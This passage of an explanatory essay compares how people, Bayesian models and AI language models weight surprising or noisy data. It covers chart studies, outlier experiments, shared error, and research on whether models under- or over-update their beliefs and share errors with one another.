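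The best strength was roughly the same whether the model had 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons. This is some evidence that people could learn a suitable strength from many similar problems and then keep using it.

Brighton (2020) argues in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* that the uncertainty in many real problems can't be expressed as probabilities. If no one can say what the right prior is, there is no optimal answer to compare a simple rule with. We can only compare the prediction errors of the methods we have, and a simple rule that predicts well under many conditions may be the best available.

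One of Brighton's examples is a burglar who committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County while living at one address. A simple way to guess where the burglar lived is to average the locations of the crimes. A more sophisticated model uses the finding that offenders commit fewer crimes farther from home, and calculates the probability that he lived in each part of the map. With all 15 crimes, the probability model located the home almost exactly and the average missed by about 1.5 km. But with random subsets of fewer than nine crimes, the average was more accurate.

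The example involves a single offender and again compares a simple rule with one specified model. Prior information about where burglars tend to live might have improved the probability model when it had data on only a few crimes. Still, a detective with five crimes and only these two methods would do better to take the average. In comments published alongside the paper by Brighton and Fenton-O'Creevy (2020), Brighton writes that whether simplicity is an advantage depends on the problem and on which complex models the simple ones are compared with.

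### What would separate the two views?

Part of the disagreement is about which method to use. A fair test would set the strength of the prior using only the training cases or other datasets, then compare the Bayesian model with take-the-best on new problems. Some of these problems should come from environments that have changed since the training data were collected. If the Bayesian model usually won with 10 or 20 cases, there would be little reason to ignore information except convenience. If estimating the prior introduced as much error as it removed, Brighton's case for robust rules would be much stronger.

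A person who tallies gives all cues equal weight, no matter how much evidence shows that one is better. A person with a strong but finite prior would also start with nearly equal weights, but would gradually come to favour the better cue. The two strategies look alike in a short experiment, and Parpart and colleagues suggest that simple rules may fit people's choices only because they resemble a more sophisticated strategy. Researchers could distinguish the two strategies with a long experiment in which one cue is clearly better.

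Researchers would have to fix the prior before seeing the results. Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, object that Bayesian modellers often adjust their assumptions until the model matches what people did, then count the match as support. For instance, one Bayesian account of a well-known card puzzle fits people's choices on the assumption that vowels and even numbers are rare. Crupi and Calzavarini argue that a model should get more credit for predicting a result than for being fitted to it afterwards.

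This standard also applies to the chart study. Once we know people's answers, it is easy to find a prior that would make those answers Bayesian. A stronger test would measure each person's prior in a separate task, use it to predict how much a new chart should change their answer, and check the prediction on both faithful and misleading samples.

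## How does the answer change with the kind of noise?

With a normal prior and normal noise, the correct weight on the sample is the same whatever its value. A viewer who should move halfway toward a mildly surprising chart should also move halfway toward an astonishing one. When the noise includes occasional large errors, such as those from a faulty instrument, an extreme sample should get less weight. If your bathroom scale shows that you gained 30 kilos overnight, you conclude that the scale is broken rather than that you probably gained 15.

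A bell curve treats very large errors as practically impossible, which mostly rules out this kind of reasoning. But real data contain errors from broken instruments and typing mistakes, and real quantities can be far more extreme than anyone expected. The right response to a surprising sample depends on whether such errors or such extreme values are more common.

### When some samples are junk

Suppose a viewer wants to estimate the slope of a line, which, unlike a correlation, can be greater than 1. Their prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in 90% of samples and 0.8 in the other 10%, and the viewer can't tell by looking which kind of sample they have.

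If people knew the sample was ordinary, they should give it a weight of 0.5. If they knew it was junk, the weight should be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06. Since they don't know, the correct weight is an average of the two, weighted by how likely the sample is to be junk.

Slopes from ordinary samples fall around the prior mean with a standard deviation of 0.28, while slopes from junk samples have a standard deviation of 0.82. A slope of 0.8, for example, is very unusual for an ordinary sample but unremarkable for a junk one, and is about 11.7 times as probable if the sample is junk. The odds of junk were 1 to 9 before the viewer saw the chart and are 1.3 to 1 afterwards, a probability of 57%. The correct weight is therefore 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.06, or about 0.25.

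| Slope in the sample | Probability that the sample is junk | Correct weight on the sample | Correct estimate | Estimate if the viewer assumes no junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 8% | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 57% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The correct estimate rises until the sample's slope is about 0.64 and then falls. A slope of 0.8 should therefore move the viewer less than a slope of 0.6. A Bayesian who assumes no junk keeps a weight of 0.5 and estimates 0.40 for the slope of 0.8, twice the correct answer. Over all samples, this Bayesian's mean squared error is 0.035, compared with 0.024 for one who allows for junk.

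Here, how surprising a sample is gives evidence about which kind of noise it has, so discounting a surprising sample more heavily isn't double counting, though it would be with purely normal noise.

### When some true values are extreme

With the two assumptions swapped, every sample has noise of 0.2, but one topic in ten has a true slope drawn from a much wider distribution (standard deviation 0.8). A surprising chart is then a sign that the topic may be one of these, so the correct weight rises from 0.52 for a slope of 0.2 to 0.75 for a slope of 0.8 and 0.90 for a slope of 1.0.

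For any chart, the correct weights in the two cases add up to 1, because a sample is the sum of a true value and an error, and we have only swapped their distributions. The swap also leaves the overall distribution of samples unchanged, so a viewer who saw thousands of charts, each on a different topic, couldn't learn from them whether to believe the surprising ones. They would need to know something about the subject or how the data were collected. A second, independent sample on the same topic would also help, because an extreme true value will show up again and an extreme error probably won't.

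Roberto Clemente's 1970 baseball season is a well-known example of an extreme true value. He batted .400 in his first 45 at-bats. The James–Stein estimator, a standard method that pulls every player's average toward the group's by the same proportion, put him at .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. He was exceptional, and less of his early success was luck than the estimate implied. Pericchi and Pérez (2025) show that priors that make exceptional values more probable can produce smaller squared errors than the James–Stein estimator.

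A distribution is heavy-tailed if it gives more probability to extreme values than a normal distribution does. Bruno de Finetti first described how heavy tails resolve a conflict between a prior and data, and Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan later developed the theory. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) gives the usual rule, which is that the estimate follows the source with the lighter tails. The estimate therefore stays close to the prior if large sampling errors are more common than extreme true values, and close to the sample if extreme true values are more common. If both distributions are normal, the estimate is a compromise between the prior and the sample, and it may lie in a region that neither supports.

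If the prior and the noise have equally heavy tails, the posterior mean stays halfway between the prior mean and the sample. But once the sample is surprising enough, the posterior has two peaks, one near the prior mean and one near the sample. The viewer should then think that either the prior mean or the sample is far from the truth, without knowing which. The halfway estimate still minimises the expected squared error, but it is unlikely to be close to the truth.

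O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review 50 years of this research in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and explain that the losing source may be rejected wholly or only partly as the conflict grows. In the junk example the rejection is partial, because the weight never falls below 0.06. O'Hagan and Pericchi also caution that the proofs cover much simpler models than statisticians routinely use. Gagnon (2021) has since studied heavy-tailed priors in regression, where they limit the damage from prior information that conflicts with the data.

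### What people do with outlying dots

People seem to read scatterplots as though the noise were normal. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, asked 3,943 adults online whether scatterplots of 6 to 66 dots went up or down. The answers closely followed the t-value that a statistician would use to test for a trend:

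t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation and n is the number of dots. For a correlation of 0.60, t is 1.7 with seven dots and 4.0 with thirty. People therefore took sample size into account without any calculation, which supports the idea that the visual format helped participants in the chart study do the same. But these scatterplots had no outliers, and a single outlier can change a t-value a lot.

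In three earlier experiments, Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2022, *Outlier Detection and Rejection in Scatterplots*) tested the effect of stray dots. They showed people 18 dots for a tenth of a second. Most of the dots lay around one line, but up to four could lie around another line with a different slope. Each experiment had ten participants, all with at least a master's degree.

In the first experiment, nobody mentioned outliers to the participants, who judged whether the trend was rising or falling and then rotated a line to fit the dots. The outliers pulled their lines almost exactly as much as they pulled a standard regression on all 18 dots, so people gave the outliers full weight. They had noticed something unusual, though, since a single outlier slowed their judgements of the trend from 478 to 550 milliseconds.

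In the second experiment, the researchers told participants to ignore outliers. This did not make their quick judgements of the trend more accurate, but it reduced the outliers' effect on the lines they drew. In the third, participants first had to report whether they saw an outlier, then draw the line. They almost always noticed an outlier more than about three standard deviations from the main trend. But when they reported one less than two standard deviations away, it still influenced their line.

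For participants who knew about the outliers, an outlier's pull on the line increased with its distance up to about 2.8 standard deviations and then decreased. In the third experiment, the pull had disappeared by 3.6 standard deviations. This resembles the correct response to junk, where a moderately surprising value has the most influence and a very surprising one has little. Ciccione and colleagues also ran a Bayesian model that dropped each dot according to its probability of being an outlier. Outliers' influence on the model levelled off at about the same distance but didn't fall, so people rejected the obvious outliers more completely than the model did.

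These experiments suggest that people can discount junk well, but mainly when they are told to look for it. However, *Comparing the effect of single outliers and outlier clusters on trend estimation* notes that in an earlier experiment by Correll and Heer, a separate cluster of outliers did not affect people's trend lines. A cluster may look like a different group of data, which would make it easier to leave out.

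In other settings, people take outliers as a bad sign even when the outliers should be reassuring. In *Patient Judgments About Hypertension Control*, participants looked at charts of a patient's blood pressure. If one or two readings were far from the others, participants thought the blood pressure was less well controlled and the risk of a heart attack was higher, whether those readings were above or below the average.

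Rejecting outlying dots would not have helped much in the name-length example. The seven dots rise together, so none of them is obviously out of place. The whole sample is misleading, and a viewer can suspect this only by comparing the sample with what they already believe.

### Extreme values in other tasks

Clarmann von Clarenau, Appelhoff and colleagues (2024) used numbers instead of charts and found that whether people discount extreme values depends on the task (*Over- and Underweighting of Extreme Values in Decisions from Sequential Samples*). They showed 586 people sequences of eight numbers, four red and four blue, at about three per second. One group judged whether the average of all eight was above or below the midpoint of the range. Another group judged whether the red or the blue numbers had the higher average.

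The researchers measured how strongly each number affected the decision. They rescaled the numbers so that the midpoint was 0 and the ends of the range were −1 and 1, and assumed that a number at distance d from the midpoint had an influence of dᵏ. If k is 1, influence is proportional to distance, so on a scale from 1 to 9, a 9 counts twice as much as a 7. The average k was 0.66 for people judging a single average, so a 9 counted only about 1.6 times as much as a 7. For people comparing two colours, k was 1.86, and a 9 counted about 3.6 times as much.

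Simulations suggest that both distortions can be useful when a person's decisions are noisy. Underweighting extreme numbers helps when each number is easy to process. When the task is so demanding that attending to one number leaves less attention for the others, it is better to concentrate on the extreme numbers, because they are the most informative.

Participants who saw numbers from a uniform distribution and those who saw numbers from a truncated bell curve weighted extremes in much the same way, with no clear difference in k. Neither distribution included junk, so the comparison didn't test whether people can learn to discount it. Still, it gives no sign that people adjust their weighting to the statistics of the data without being told to.

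In *Dissecting Bayes* (Ota and Maloney, 2024), people also gave extreme points too much influence. Participants saw 5 or 30 points from a two-dimensional bell curve and could slide the whole group up a screen. The computer then drew one new point from the shifted distribution. Participants earned more the higher it landed, but if it crossed a line near the top, they earned nothing or lost 500 points from their score, depending on the trial.

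To choose the best position, a participant has to estimate how widely the points are spread. The lowest point is as informative about this as the highest, so an ideal Bayesian gives them equal influence in opposite directions. Ota and Maloney used regression to estimate how much each point affected people's choices. The highest point had two to three times as much influence as it should have, and points far from the line had almost none. A rule based only on the highest point explained people's choices better than the Bayesian model.

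### Outlier blindness

People may also discount surprising values before they reason about them. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford (2021), in *Outlier Blindness*, propose that the brain has a limited capacity for telling values apart and uses most of it on values it encounters often, so rare values look more alike than they are. Their model also implies that people perceive an extreme value as less extreme than it is.

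They tested this with 63 students, who had to say which of two grey rectangles was darker, or that they were the same. After 40 trials with, for example, mostly light greys, the students saw a pair of much darker ones. They answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with 79% when the same pair followed 40 trials with similar shades. After five trials the effect was small, with accuracies of 72% and 75%, and after three there was no difference.

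This kind of discounting depends on how surprising a shade is in its context, since the same shade can be an outlier in one context and ordinary in another. If it applies to charts, a viewer who expected a weak relationship would see a steep one as less steep. That would help if the chart was wrong, but the perceptual system can't distinguish mistakes from real extremes, so it would discount both. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford are mainly concerned about the discounting of real extremes. Very large gains and losses happen in financial markets, and investors who perceive them as smaller than they are will take too much risk. But the experiment measured how well people distinguish shades of grey, so its relevance to slopes or share prices is an assumption.

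### Errors that all the data share

So far, the errors in different samples have been independent, and within an ordinary sample, dots that are too high tend to offset dots that are too low. The noise in an average therefore shrinks as the sample grows. But some errors affect every data point in the same way. For instance, if a survey about sleep and social media recruits only patients at a sleep clinic, recruiting more of them won't make it representative.

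Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, complained that statisticians working on robust methods concentrated too much on outliers and heavy tails. He wanted them to consider other problems too, including serial dependence, where successive errors are related.

To see what shared error does, let b be its standard deviation and n the number of dots. Independent noise has a variance of about 1/(n − 1) for a weak correlation, so the correct weight on the sample is

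w = t² / (t² + b² + 1/(n − 1))

The table uses a prior with t = 0.2 and compares data without shared error to data with b = 0.2.

| Number of dots | Correct weight without shared error | Correct weight with shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

With shared error, the weight on the data never exceeds 0.5, however much data there is. A Bayesian who overlooks the shared error will practically ignore the prior once there are 3,000 dots. Their typical error will be about 0.20, no better than if they had ignored the data, but they will believe it is 0.02.

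Looking for outliers won't reveal this problem, because the dots agree with one another. The viewer needs to know how the data were collected or have a good reason to find the result implausible. People may not naturally think about how the data were collected. *Are All Data Created Equal?* (Lindskog and Winman, 2014) describes a model in which people judge a population by recalling a few observations and assuming that the population resembles those observations. This process doesn't correct for a biased selection.

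Shared error also changes which samples people should be wary of. In the chart study, participants discounted small samples the most, which is right if the errors are independent. With shared error, an ordinary statistical calculation overstates certainty most when the sample is large, so a person's doubts could be most valuable there.

### Where discounting helps and where it harms

The simplest human habit to evaluate is giving every sample too little weight. The table compares a viewer who always uses a weight of 0.3 with one who uses 0.5, the correct weight when the prior and the noise are both normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The values are mean squared errors over all samples.

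| Rule | Normal prior and noise | 10% junk samples | Shared error of 0.2 added | 10% extreme true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Weight of 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Ignoring the data | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Bayes with the correct model | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.024 |

Discounting helps when the samples contain junk or shared error that the statistical model doesn't account for. With these numbers, the viewer who uses 0.3 does better once more than about 3% of samples are junk. When the problem is junk, a viewer could do better still by discounting only the surprising samples. For shared error, a constant discount is nearly as good as the correct model, because the correct weight doesn't depend on how surprising a sample is.

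Discounting the evidence makes almost no difference when the sample agrees with the prior, or when the dataset is large and has no shared error. With 3,000 dots, a viewer who discounted the evidence by the same proportion as in the table would give it a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.99.

Discounting does slight harm when the noise is normally distributed. It does much more when true values are sometimes extreme, where a weight of 0.3 increases the error by 50%. A viewer who discounts this way makes the largest absolute adjustments to the samples they should believe.

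The chart study used normal noise in both experiments. Experiment 2 doubled the uncertainty, which widened the noise but didn't add faulty data or biased selection. Participants therefore couldn't benefit from recognising bad data, and the study didn't test how well they would do it. An analyst with real data may have a better reason to discount a surprising result, such as knowing that a sensor often fails or that a survey reached only volunteers. The same analyst should be slower to dismiss a surprising figure for book sales or stock market losses, where extreme values are often real.

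## Do AI models judge extreme samples as people do?

Nobody appears to have published a test of language models, or of vision-language models, which also accept images, on the chart study's task. When Koonchanok and Reda wrote about people outperforming "an ideal AI machine", they meant their two Bayesian calculations. Real AI models work differently. A language model learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, so it has probably picked up common opinions about sleep and social media. A vision-language model may misread a chart. Either may answer the same question differently each time.

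People had priors that resembled the crowd's, gave the sample little weight, and made individual errors that largely cancelled out in the average. Researchers have tested AI models for something close to each of these three findings, but most of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones.

### What a direct test would look like

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the study's 24 trials and then running the informed agent from the model's own stated prior.

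Each sample should appear as both a chart and a list of numbers, and each of these should come in two versions, one with the real names of the quantities and one with just "x" and "y". If a model discounted misleading samples only when the quantities had their real names, the discounting would come from its prior knowledge of the topic. If it discounted them only when they were charts, it might just be misreading the dots. Researchers would also have to ask each question many times, perhaps 30, to separate the model's average error from the spread of its answers.

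Some of the topics should be new, with true correlations taken from measured data, because a model may have learned the crowd beliefs that the study used. A recent model may also have seen some of the true values printed in the paper during training.

### Do models share the crowd's priors?

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) offers the closest comparison with people. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a problem that 294 people had answered in an earlier study. In the problem, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimate the chance that the man is the doctor, then estimate it again after learning that one of the two recently performed surgery. They also estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the Bayesian answer can be calculated.

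Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, as people had. But in at least 99% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If no nurses perform surgery, anyone who does must be a doctor, whatever the prior, so the experiment is a weak test of how the models use their priors. It does show that their answers can be rigid. When Claude estimated the shares first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When it estimated them last, its median final answer was 95%. People's answers also depended on the order of the questions, but less strongly.

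There is better evidence that models share priors with one another. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The answers came from 15 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the dividing line typically at about two million. The strength of this bias varied, and a model in the middle of the range would estimate a true value of 1,000 as about 10,000.

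A Bayesian with a prior shrinks estimates toward a central value, and people do the same when they judge magnitudes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, this tendency explained only about 17% of the error that a model repeated on each question. Even with it removed, different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The models may have learned the same mistaken beliefs from similar text, although Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that features of the questions could also be responsible. The study had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether people would have made the same mistakes.

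### Models that move too little

People gave the dots about three-quarters of the weight that the informed agent gave them. To find out whether language models also under-react, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the probabilities that models assign to sentences. One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite author:

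1. Before any evidence, find how probable the model considers "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the speaker's favourite.
2. Find how probable it considers the statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers, given each favourite. The ratio of these probabilities is the likelihood ratio.
3. Add the statement to the text and measure the probabilities of the two authors again.

Bayes' rule requires an update equal to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If a model follows the rule, a graph of its actual updates against the required ones has a slope of 1. Imran and colleagues tested this on 6,460 combinations of statements and alternatives, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

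Every model under-updated. The gradient, which is the weight on evidence, c, in Grether's equation, ranged from 0.295 to 0.482 in the results for the smaller and larger models of each family. At 0.482, evidence that should move a belief from 50% to 90% would move it to only 74%.

Measurement error may explain some of the shortfall. If the probabilities in step 2 are noisy estimates of what the model has learned, the gradient will be too low. For the largest Qwen model, the correlation between required and actual updates was 0.743. If noise in the required updates caused all of the scatter, correcting for it would raise the gradient from 0.482 to 0.482 / 0.743², or 0.87, which is much closer to 1 but still below it.

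The larger models in most families had gradients closer to 1. All of them had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Imran and colleagues couldn't explain the under-updating, though it was related to how improbable the models found the evidence.

### Models that move too far

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found the opposite. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another AI model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The prompt also stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The model answered 2,000 questions under every condition.

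In half of the conditions, the researchers hid the model's first answer from it, which can't be done with people because they remember what they said. The researchers compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. The table shows the difference in percentage points. A positive number means the model was too confident in its first answer.

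| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agreed | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagreed | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have. Agreeing advice changed it by about the right amount, 1.095 times the ideal. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%, but a change 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, so the model would switch answers. Even when the prompt said that the adviser was right only half the time, which makes the advice worthless, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

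Seeing its first answer made the model more confident in that answer, even without new information. After correcting for this, Kumaran and colleagues still found that opposing advice had twice the ideal effect. They also found that GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight.

The chart study displayed participants' predictions beside the sample. A model that sees its own prediction might stick to it and so resist a misleading chart. In a new conversation without the prediction, the same model might over-react to any chart that contradicted its prior. A test on charts should therefore be run both with and without the prediction shown. However, a model that defers to a confident adviser may not be swayed by data, such as a chart of seven points.

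### Weighting noisy information

People looking at a chart have to judge its reliability for themselves, without the stated accuracy that comes with advice. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested models in a situation closer to this, using a set of tests called BayesBench. Nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick, estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the length of a conversation.

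Models could see earlier trials from the same session, which gave them an idea of the usual range. Their estimates often drifted toward the middle of that range, as people's do. To see whether this was a sensible response to uncertainty, Ma and colleagues blurred the images, warned the model that the data were noisy, or showed it more earlier trials, each of which should make a model rely more on its prior. More accurate models generally made this shift more often. The score counted only the direction of each change, so it doesn't measure whether a model discounted a blurred image by the right amount.

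Ma and colleagues also presented three of the tasks as text and an image together. If the errors in the two sources are independent, the best weighted average gives the noisier source less weight, as Bayes' rule does with a prior and a sample. If the standard deviation of a model's errors is 0.02 with text alone and 0.10 with the image alone, the image should get a weight of only about 4%. GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect on the path task with text alone, but it gave the image too much weight when it had both. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average, which suggests that it combined the sources in a more complex way.

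Many of the models gave blurred images less weight in the line-length task, so at least some can discount unreliable data without being told to. But blur is a visible sign of unreliability, and a chart of seven dots can be misleading even when the image is sharp.

### Why the direction differs

The strength of the evidence alone can't explain why models over-react in one experiment and under-react in another. Kumaran and colleagues used the same range of adviser accuracies for agreeing and opposing advice, but the model over-reacted strongly only to opposing advice, so contradiction itself seems to affect how the model responds.

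Training is another possible reason. Imran and colleagues tested models trained only to predict text, while Kumaran and colleagues tested models also trained to follow instructions. Instruction training may make a model more likely to change its answer when someone disagrees, though neither experiment isolated its effect. The experiments also measured beliefs differently. A model's probability for the words "Jane Austen" depends partly on how the sentence is phrased, while choosing between two labelled answers is closer to answering a direct question.

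The amount of earlier evidence may matter too. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games. The model's updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small later. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models that reason before answering over-reacted to new results while searching for the best candidate in biochemical datasets. Their written reasoning and their choices implied similar beliefs, so the over-reaction went beyond emphatic wording.

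Newer and larger models tend to follow Bayes' rule more closely. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 evidence from historical criminal trials in London. Without instructions on how to update, the large models formed beliefs about guilt that roughly matched Bayesian calculations, although the order of the evidence had some effect. Smaller models were more erratic. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring an unknown quantity from evidence that arrived over several turns of a conversation, but they weren't reliably better at using it to predict what would happen next.

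Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated from information in a prompt. With modern reasoning and the ability to run code, the models did much better and could closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

A model that writes a program to combine its prior with the dots is making the same calculation as the informed agent. If it does this well, it will be more accurate than people on most charts, but less accurate than their average on the extreme samples where the informed agent was too. A model that under-updates would be less affected by those samples, but only because it gives too little weight to all evidence.

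### Can models read the chart?

A model can also seem to resist a misleading chart because it can't see the pattern. *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 10 kinds of question about 1,000 small datasets, each drawn as 14 types of chart. GPT-4o, the best of the four, answered 85.0% of questions correctly on bar charts with printed values but 69.1% on pie charts of the same data. Its accuracy was 41.2% when a chart showed values only through the position of its marks, as a scatterplot does, and 17.6% when a chart showed them only through length.

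*Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs* (Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The study repeated William Cleveland and Robert McGill's classic chart-reading experiments with GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2-Vision, and concluded that the models beat people at comparing values in bar and pie charts. But this conclusion may come from a mix-up of units. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the human errors appear to be in percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on bar charts corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06. If that means 6 percentage points, the model did worse than people, whose typical error was about 2 points.

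Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the same charts are difficult for models and people. To compare their patterns of errors, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 851 questions from six chart-reading tests, asking each question 10 times. For each test, it correlated each model's share of correct answers on each question with people's share.

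The correlation between people and the most human-like model on each test ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, counting only answers in a valid format. The correlation between two random halves of the human participants was much higher, at 0.89 to 1.00 after a correction for the smaller groups. GPT-4V, generally the best model, was especially far behind people on icon arrays, the chart type for which the average answer of the chart study's participants was most accurate. Human results may therefore be a poor guide to which charts suit a model.

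All these chart-reading models are now old. Verma and colleagues note that newer models, such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, can solve many complex chart problems, but that we need careful comparisons to know whether they solve them as people do.

A much simpler program can match one part of human chart reading very closely. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a model of early human vision to turn scatterplots into about 1,000 image statistics, which describe features such as the direction and coarseness of edges. They then trained a linear classifier on these statistics to decide which of two scatterplots had the higher correlation, giving it the right answers but no human judgements. Khairi Reda also co-wrote the chart study.

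They then measured how far apart two correlations had to be for the classifier to choose correctly 75% of the time. For correlations around 0.4, this threshold was about 0.1. Across six levels of correlation, the classifier's thresholds closely matched people's average thresholds, and both the classifier and people were better at telling stronger correlations apart.

This suggests that people can judge correlation from the overall texture of an image, without locating each dot. But the classifier had no prior beliefs, and its scatterplots had 100 dots and no labels, so nothing in them could seem implausible. It reproduced people's average thresholds but not the variation between individuals. A machine can therefore detect a steep rise in seven dots as well as people do without reproducing their doubts about what the dots mean.

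### Do repeated answers average out?

People had an advantage in the chart study because they made different mistakes from one another, which averaging removed. If a model makes the same mistake every time, averaging its repeated answers won't remove it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this by splitting each error into two parts. One is the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the other is what remains in a single answer. Averaging removes only the second part. If ρ is the share of the variance in errors that comes from the first part, N answers are worth

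N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For answers from the same model, ρ was 0.906, so 30 of them were worth about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error of one answer by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and centred on the true value, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Making the models' answers more random changed the error by about 1% at most. Letting copies of a model debate for three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

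For comparison, the chart study's published figures suggest that averaging 30 people would reduce the typical error by about 65% on samples whose correlation was 0.4 too high. This estimate assumes that people's remaining errors were independent and leaves out any mistake they shared about a particular topic, so the real reduction would be smaller. The tasks and measures of error also differ, but the gap between 65% and 1.7% is large.

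Thirty answers from one model are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people. Psychologists have found that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging different people's. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) looked for the same effect in AI models, using 30 answers to each of 15 questions about objects in containers. Averaging greatly improved weak models but didn't help the strongest one. On the same questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič found a median improvement of 2.1% and a maximum of 21.7%.

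Different models match different people most closely, but the models also share errors. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between errors from different models was 0.591, so one answer from each of 30 such models gives about as much information as 1.65 independent answers. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average for teams of copies of one model, but no combination did better than the most accurate model alone.

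Larger and more recent models show similar problems on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was worth about two independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

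*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared a crowd of models with a crowd of people. The 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro, estimated the probabilities of events listed on a play-money prediction market. Douven scored each answer by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

On 94 questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended, the plain average of the models' probabilities scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. A weighted combination, fitted to earlier questions, scored 0.241. The weights depended little on each model's accuracy and tended to be larger for models whose errors were less like the others'. On the original set of 208 questions, the plain average had about twice the error of the market's probabilities, even when Douven used market prices from before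 the newest models' training data ended.

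## What happens to an AI's score when human judgement is taken as the truth?

Douven could score the models' probabilities because the events on the prediction market eventually either happened or didn't. Many AI evaluations have no outcome to wait for, so they use a human answer as the reference. The score then measures how closely a model agrees with people, which is the same as accuracy only if the people are right.

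Suppose a person and an AI both have a prior mean of 0 and see a sample with a correlation of 0.60. The person gives the sample a weight of 0.3, like the under-reacting viewer in the earlier comparison with a Bayesian, and answers 0.18. The AI gives it the Bayesian weight of 0.5 and answers 0.30. If the evaluation uses the person's answer as ground truth, it records an error of 0.12 for the AI, whatever the true correlation is.

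| True value | Person's real error | AI's real error | AI's error against the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The person is closer to the truth in the first row and the AI is closer in the second, but the AI gets the same score in both.

### Scoring many estimates

Over many samples, the mean squared error that the evaluation measures is

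measured error = AI's error + person's error − 2 × (average product of their errors)

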